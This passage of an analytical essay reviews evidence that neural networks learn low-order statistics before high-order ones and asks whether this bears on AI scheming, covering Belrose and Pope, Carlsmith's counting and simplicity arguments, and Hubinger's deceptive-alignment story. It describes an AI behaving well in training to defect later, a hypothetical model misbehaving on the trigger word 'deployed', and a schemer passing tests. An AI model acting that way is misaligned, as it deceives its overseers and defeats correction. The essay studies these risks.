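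This is good evidence that the order continues beyond pairs, with some reservations. Rende and colleagues produced each clone by repeatedly replacing tokens in real stories, and they acknowledge that traces of the originals may remain. The deeper transformers also imitated the stories better overall, so the clones differ in general quality as well as in how many tokens can interact. Because even the simplest clone allows three tokens to interact, the experiment doesn't test whether models learn single-token statistics before pairs. The losses on the simpler clones levelled off, with no sign of the early rise seen in Pythia.

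A smaller experiment avoids the problem of imperfect clones. Rende and colleagues generated artificial sequences from a ten-token vocabulary with known four-token interactions, and trained one of their special three-layer transformers on them. The loss paused first at the level of the best possible pairwise model and then at that of the best three-token model, before reaching the four-token level. The network clearly learned one order of interaction after another, although they had designed both the data and the network to make the orders easy to separate.

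### Grammar and internal features

Belrose and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), as consistent with their results. In it, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues trained small transformers and tracked their performance on 67 grammar tests. Each test has 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell", and the model should give the acceptable one a higher probability. Models of different sizes learned the tests in a similar order. Early in training, their pattern of successes and failures resembled a unigram model's, but the resemblance soon faded.

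The match was only partial even at the start. The unigram model failed eight of the tests completely, but a small GPT-2 model passed four of those eight from the outset. Early on, the small GPT-2 resembled a network that receives the preceding words without their order more than it resembled any n-gram model. Such a network can combine many words from anywhere in the preceding text, so it is not limited to low-order statistics. The results from Choshen and colleagues therefore support a looser claim, that language models start with crude cues and later become sensitive to sentence structure.

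In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) used a crosscoder, a tool that finds matching features in different checkpoints of a model, to see which features mattered for subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, important features at earlier checkpoints often responded to fragments of words, such as "-ans". Later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. New features for grammatical categories kept appearing after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

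More abstract features are not necessarily of higher order, though. A feature that responds to every preposition may depend on a single token, just as a feature for "-ans" does. The main comparison by Bayazit and colleagues also starts later in training, after a billion tokens (roughly step 500), when Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text had already passed its first low point.

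## Whether the learning order bears on AI scheming

Two of the paper's authors have argued elsewhere that training is very unlikely to produce scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power or pursue other goals later. The paper makes no claim about scheming. In its impact statement, Belrose and colleagues write only that they hope their work will help people build "more robust and predictable machine learning models".

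### What the authors said elsewhere

In February 2024, the month the paper first came out as a preprint, Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Most of the essay attacks arguments for expecting scheming. One short passage makes a positive case that the inductive biases of training point the other way, for four reasons:

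- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, while scheming seems to involve chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to fit into a shallow network.
- Networks have a frequency bias, meaning that they tend to fit functions that vary slowly with the input before those that vary quickly. A schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.
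- There is no plausible account of inductive biases that favours scheming. Belrose and Pope trace the idea to speculation about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and that no real computer can carry out.
- Brain regions are a closer comparison to trained networks, and an isolated language cortex doesn't scheme.

This list does not include the learning order, though frequency bias is closely related. The other reasons are fairly weak. A language model that writes out its reasoning can work through a long chain of steps even if each step is shallow. An isolated language cortex doesn't scheme, but whole people misrepresent themselves to pass tests, get jobs and win elections, as one reader replied.

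Belrose and Pope promised to discuss inductive biases in more detail in a later post, which Belrose expected to write within "the next month or two". The forum LessWrong lists later posts, up to May 2026, that link to the essay. The promised one isn't among them, so it probably never appeared.

Belrose explained in comments that by simplicity she meant that networks with randomly chosen weights tend, under weak assumptions, to compute functions that vary slowly with their input. She thought this counted against scheming. She did not mean Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and "would be shocked" if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with it.

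According to the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Nora Belrose* (2024), neural networks' progression from simple to complex patterns "could have important implications for AI safety". The description doesn't specify the implications, and the wording is the podcast's, not Belrose's.

### The counting argument

The essay mainly criticizes *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The report sets out the counting argument, which starts from the claim that a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since scoring well now would help it pursue that goal later. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself prefers a "hazy" version, which concludes only that the possibility deserves substantial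 weight.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers by training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions solve those 992 problems correctly, and nearly all of them are wrong almost everywhere else, yet trained networks do learn to add.

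They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule's answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

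Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that the addition example counts functions when it should count the algorithms that could compute them. He argued that any counting method worth using has to predict that networks generalise. Belrose answered that nobody had presented any mathematics for the counting argument about schemers. She also rejected methods that compare programs of different lengths, because training adjusts the weights of a network whose size and structure are fixed. Hubinger accepted counting settings of the actual weights, but thought that nobody understood them well enough to do it. His objection weakens the comparison with addition, but it doesn't supply the count that the argument for scheming needs.

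Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an analogy. If we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Learning that Bob recently played golf, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much, but learning that he loves Mexican food should. Similarly, Carlsmith wrote, good evidence that training disfavours schemers could quickly outweigh a counting argument, and he encouraged Belrose and Pope to develop that evidence.

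This seems right, and it gives counting a modest role. In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works. For example, most DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse might produce a blob without legs, yet evolution easily produces legs.

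### The simplicity argument

A second argument for expecting scheming is based on the idea that training favours simple models. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned model needs the goal its trainers intended, which may be complicated. Hubinger has argued for this reason that a bias towards simplicity favours deception, although he thinks a bias towards fast computation would favour honest models.

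Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but estimates that the advantage is tiny. Any highly capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, whatever its own goal is, so a simpler goal only shortens the label that marks which concept is the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal needs at most about 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer also has to work out when to behave and when to defect, and Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal.

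### Four senses of "simple"

The two sides often mean different things by "simple". The meanings can differ widely, as they do for the rule that a string has an even number of b's.

| Sense of "simple" | What it means | Is the even-number-of-b's rule simple? |
|---|---|---|
| Low moment order | The network relies on means and covariances, or on single tokens and pairs | No, every letter matters jointly |
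| Low frequency | The output changes slowly as the input changes | No, swapping any a for a b reverses the answer |
| Short description | A short program can compute the function | Yes |
| Large share of parameter space | Many settings of the weights give the same function | It depends on the network |

The gap grows with the length of the string. For strings of 100 letters, the rule still takes one sentence to state, but if all the strings that obey it are equally likely, the frequencies of groups of up to 99 letters don't reveal it. A bias towards low-order statistics is therefore different from a bias towards short descriptions.

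Judging simplicity by statistical order or by frequency gives the same result for this rule, but the two measures can differ. The perceptron that Refinetti and colleagues studied came to use higher-order statistics during training, while its boundary between the classes stayed a straight line.

A function's description length is also only loosely tied to its share of parameter space. Carlsmith cites experiments in which random weights produced simple functions more often than complicated ones. He also discusses the Levin bound, a theorem that sets an upper limit on the probability of getting a given function from random weights. Apart from a constant, the limit halves with each extra bit in the function's shortest description. Because it is only an upper limit, a function with a short description can still be rare. Carlsmith suspects the bound is close to trivial, since it seems to hold for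 any distribution over the weights.

The learning-order experiments concern moment order, while the simplicity argument for scheming mostly concerns the description length of goals. A schemer could have a goal with a short description and still rely on very high-order patterns to pursue it, so the experiments neither support nor refute the simplicity argument.

### From the learning order to scheming

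Someone might still use the learning order to argue against scheming. Neither the paper nor the essay makes this argument, so the version below is a reconstruction, as are the objections not attributed to a named person.

1. Networks learn low-order structure before high-order structure.
2. Scheming depends on high-order structure.
3. What a network learns first shapes the model it finally becomes.
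4. Training therefore disfavours scheming.

The experiments support the claim about learning order well, but only for certain kinds of training. The networks mostly started from random weights and learned to classify images, remove noise or predict text. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of scheming concerns goal-directed models trained on varied tasks with long time horizons. Developers usually begin such training with a network that has already learned much high-order structure. None of the experiments shows the order in which such a network would continue to learn.

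Scheming plausibly depends on high-order structure, because planning a deception means keeping track of how many facts relate to each other. But recognising the moment to defect could be easy. Suppose the word "deployed" appears in a model's instructions only after its release. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees the word is reacting to a single token, the lowest-order feature of text. Its behaviour also stays the same under nearly every other change to the text, so frequency bias might do little to prevent it. A simple cue can therefore change a model's behaviour drastically, although this alone isn't scheming, which also requires the model to have a reason to wait for the cue.

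Honest work also depends on high-order structure, because a model has to combine many parts of a text to follow long instructions and understand what its user wants. If the learning order delays scheming, it probably also delays most of the abilities that make a model useful. The learning order is evidence against scheming only to the extent that a schemer needs more high-order structure than an equally capable honest model, and nobody has measured that difference.

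The weakest premise is that early learning shapes the final model. Image classifiers lose much of their early sensitivity to low-order statistics. In the Pythia models, loss on random text reached its early low point within the first 0.2 per cent of training. The later work on token frequencies found that some information from this phase survives, but information about common words places no obvious limit on what a model will eventually pursue.

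*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) treats the influence of early training as an open question. If training is highly path-dependent, small differences along the way can lead to very different models. As evidence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that were trained further on the same data but sometimes generalised quite differently. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution whatever happens early on. As evidence for this case, he cites networks that make little progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then find the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, which would make the learning order nearly irrelevant to the final model.

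Even if all three premises held, they would imply only that scheming is less likely than it would otherwise be. The experiments measured accuracy, loss and sensitivity to statistics, not goals, and they provide no basis for a figure such as 0.1 per cent.

### The order in which abilities develop

The order in which a model acquires concepts and goals bears more directly on scheming than the order in which it learns statistics. In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, David Wheaton argued that scheming has less than a 1 per cent chance of arising by default. In his account, a schemer must pursue goals, care about outcomes beyond the current training episode, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is in training. He expects language models to learn what following directions and behaving ethically mean before they have strong goals of their own, because they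 are trained on enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them to act. Further training can then direct them towards those concepts. Wheaton also sees little reason for gradient descent to produce long-term goals, because each step only improves performance on the current batch. The dangerous case, in his view, is a model that acquires its own goal before it understands the intended one.

Hubinger fears something close to that case. He expects a model to begin with rough proxies for what its trainers want. In one experiment, for example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at that end of the level. While training improves such proxies, the model also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. It can then score well either by adopting the trainers' goal or by keeping its own goal and behaving as the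 trainers want. Hubinger thinks deception is easier because adopting exactly the right goal would take a long series of small corrections.

Carlsmith called a story of this general kind possibly the most common argument for expecting scheming, and pointed out that Belrose and Pope's essay didn't address it separately. Hubinger and Wheaton agree that training a model only to predict text probably won't produce a schemer, but they disagree about what happens when developers then train it on more complex objectives.

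The learning-order experiments can't settle this disagreement. A model must learn high-order structure both to understand what its trainers want and to know that it is in training, so the order in which networks learn moments doesn't show which comes first.

### Simplicity as a hazard

A preference for simple patterns can also make a model less safe. Hubinger describes networks that learn to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another. When the colours are swapped, the networks classify by colour. We would expect this from the learning order, because colour affects the average values of pixels, while shape depends on how pixels relate to each other. If the trainers wanted a shape detector, the preference for low-order statistics has given them the wrong model.

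Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that something similar could happen with human values. Their mathematics comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to different settings of the weights in light of the data. They compare a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse with a complex one that fits better. Leaving out smaller terms, the balance between them after n examples is

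log(P_simple / P_complex) ≈ (λ_complex − λ_simple) · log n − (L_simple − L_complex) · n

where P is a solution's probability, L is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. A solution has a low λ if it sits in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. This is closest to the parameter-space sense of "simple".

Suppose the complex solution has a λ that is 10 higher and a loss that is 0.01 lower. The simple solution is then more probable until n reaches about 9,100, where 0.01n overtakes 10 log n. If the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut, training could settle on it even though more data would eventually favour the intended behaviour.

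Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so the formula doesn't predict when a real network will switch. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small transformer approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one, but there the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised the training tasks.

Learning a shortcut is also different from scheming. The agent that ran to the right had no hidden plan, and varying the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, as a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay points out. A schemer would be harder to correct because it would look for the answer its trainers wanted and give it. The learning order is therefore a better reason to worry about crude shortcuts than to be confident that scheming won't happen.

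The evidence on how alignment training generalises is also mixed. Another comment on the essay notes that language models trained to follow instructions with English examples can also follow them in other languages. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research showing that safety fine-tuning, the further training meant to make a model behave safely, can easily be undone. They worry that a model's good behaviour may be more fragile than its abilities when it moves from training to deployment. None of this shows whether a model is scheming, and good test scores couldn't rule it out, because a capable schemer would try to pass the tests.
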